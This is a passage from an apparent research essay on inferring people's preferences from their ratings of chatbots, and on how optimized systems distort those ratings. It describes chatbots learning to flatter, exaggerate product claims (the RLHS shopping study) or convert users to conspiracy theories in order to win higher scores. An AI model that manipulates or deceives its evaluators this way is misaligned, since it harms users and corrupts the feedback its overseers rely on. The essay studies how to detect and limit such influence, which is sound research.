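| Hers at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how her preferences develop | It may allow the system to do almost nothing |
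| Her immediate reaction only | Clickbait still wins |
| A single privileged one, such as her informed judgment | Someone has to decide which judgment that is |
| Every one she could come to have, each of which must find the system no worse than its absence | Doing nothing may be the only option |

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who would hate the first one and rate it −100. But seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. After three rounds the total would be −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his in-the-moment ratings will convert him. A system that uses only his final judgment has an even stronger incentive to convert him, because he will approve of the first theory in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues think that chatbot training usually resembles this use of final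 judgments, since evaluators judge a response after it has affected them.

Using Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but it would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into a life he turns out to dislike, and will keep encouraging him to write even after he finds this out.

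Endorsed preferences avoid some of these problems because they depend on facts and reflection rather than on a date. The strongest objection to them is that someone has to choose the facts and decide how much reflection is enough. If the chatbot supplies the facts, it can influence what people endorse as easily as what they rate highly. Even a well-chosen standard doesn't stop a system from changing people while it pursues their goals, as happened to Derek.

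*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in any one step. The right baseline for measuring a shift depends on context, so researchers might compare an educational system with a human tutor rather than with no help at all. Such limits would slow harmful influence without requiring anyone to settle which preferences are right. But they limit the size of a change, not its direction, so they could permit a small harmful shift and block a large beneficial one. A developer would also need to measure the shift using evidence that the system hadn't distorted.

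### Earlier ratings and better-informed evaluators

A developer can infer preferences from ratings that people gave before training began. This assumes that their standards haven't changed since and that the earlier responses varied in the aspects that matter now. In the flattery example, the earlier ratings would make the effect of flattery measurable again, because some of the answers lacked it. Its inferred weight would still be +0.5, since people can like flattery whether or not training produced it. The earlier ratings also couldn't show how people respond to a technique that the earlier model never used, such as inventing statistics.

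Ratings of another system's responses have similar limits, and the responses may be very different. Findeis and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one released to the public and the other entered on Chatbot Arena. They scored each difference from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a trait doesn't distinguish the versions. The arena version scored 0.97 for greater verbosity and 0.95 for greater enthusiasm. Weights inferred from votes on that version would describe reactions to responses that users of the public version seldom saw. Separate votes on other models favored verbosity, at 0.16 on the same scale, but the comparison doesn't show whether Meta tuned the arena version to win votes.

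Evaluators with more time or knowledge should be harder to fool if they can check what the system misrepresents. In another dataset, two sets of expert annotators favored verbose responses with strengths of 0.30 and 0.32, compared with 0.37 for both sets of non-experts. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler rules. But the difference is small, and experts may have had good reasons to like longer responses.

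Checking a random sample of responses thoroughly would be a more direct protection. Some evaluators could try the advice on a stained cloth before rating it, while others rated it at a glance. If flattery had a weight of +0.5 in the quick ratings and −0.5 in the careful ones, the developer would know that it sways people and that it makes the advice worse. Lang and colleagues likewise mention combining a few judgments based on full information, which are harder to collect, with many that are easier to collect.

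### Feedback after the outcome is known

Waiting for consequences can correct an evaluator's false expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that helped people shop. The shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but had to ask the chatbot which products met it. Buying an unsuitable product gave a utility of −1, and buying nothing gave 0. Buying a suitable product gave a utility equal to the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough gave 0.8.

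The researchers trained one chatbot on feedback given right after the conversation and another on feedback given after the shopper learned whether the purchase met the requirement. During training, an LLM played the shopper and simulated the result of each purchase. Once the shopper had chosen a product, the chatbot's claims about it couldn't change the simulated result, so exaggerating did less to improve the later feedback. Two hundred real people then tried the chatbots.

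| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between a chatbot that helped shoppers and one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings had no detectable relation to utility.

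This is good evidence for hindsight ratings where the outcome is quick and easy to check. However, the researchers assigned participants their requirements, and people who bought nothing learned nothing further. A chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a purchase could therefore avoid a low rating, much as Williams and colleagues' booking system learned to discourage trips. Liang and colleagues also compared overall ratings rather than aspect weights, so the study doesn't show whether an inference method would recover better weights from hindsight ratings.

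Hindsight helps less when the system has changed what the evaluator wants, because this relies on her judging the result by the same standard she would have used before the conversation. A shopper who finds that her television lacks 8K resolution will lower her rating, but Bob will still be satisfied with his conversion when he looks back on it.

### Comparing rounds and reviewing the inferences

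A developer could also estimate the weights again after each round of training and investigate any that change. This assumes that the evaluators and prompts stay comparable. Including a fixed set of responses in every round would help test that assumption. If people rated the fixed responses as before but their estimated weight on flattery rose, the chatbot had probably found more effective ways to flatter. If their ratings of the fixed responses also changed, the evaluators might have changed. Each round would also need some responses without flattery, because the weight on flattery couldn't be estimated if every response flattered.

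People can review an inferred preference before it becomes part of a reward. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method in which participants choose between responses and see, in plain language, what the model has inferred from their choices. They can confirm or remove each inference or, in another version, move it to a different category. The method turns these corrections into a starting estimate and refits the model, pulling its weights towards that estimate. If the owner of the shirt removed "prefers compliments", her weight on flattery would move from +0.5 towards 0. To bring it down to −0.5, she would need a way to say that she dislikes flattery.

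Review relies on people understanding the description and having a real opinion about it. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people often agree with abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and may respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". They suggest presenting such pairs to check consistency. In one survey by Bell and colleagues, 50 people each judged six individual principles. For an inferred principle such as "is supportive", reviewers would also need to see some of the choices it was inferred from, because the phrase could describe either comfort or flattery. Reviewers also can't reject an influence that the method failed to detect.

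### The missing test on an optimized system

A limited search found no published test of principle lists, sparse features or user models on ratings of a system optimized to raise those ratings. It also found no study that tracked inferred weights across training rounds. The comparison of the two Maverick versions comes closest, but it examines their responses, not the preferences that people's ratings of those responses would imply.

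Researchers could run the test with a shopping chatbot, where they can check the outcomes. They would train it for several rounds on real people's immediate ratings, saving a version before training and after each round. For comparison, they would train a second series of versions on whether each purchase met the shopper's requirement. People would rate responses from every version twice, immediately and again after seeing the verified facts. The researchers would also edit some responses to add or remove only flattery or a single false claim, to measure how each affects both ratings.

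The researchers would then apply Inverse Constitutional AI, WIMHF and a model of individual users to the immediate ratings alone. If influence misleads these methods, they should keep predicting immediate ratings well but predict the informed ratings less accurately with each round. Flattery might also disappear from the results once nearly every response contained it, and adding unflattering responses back into the data would show whether the lack of variation caused this. The researchers could also check whether the user model's description of each person predicts how much that person lowers their rating after seeing the facts. If it does, the model has partly learned who is easy to mislead.
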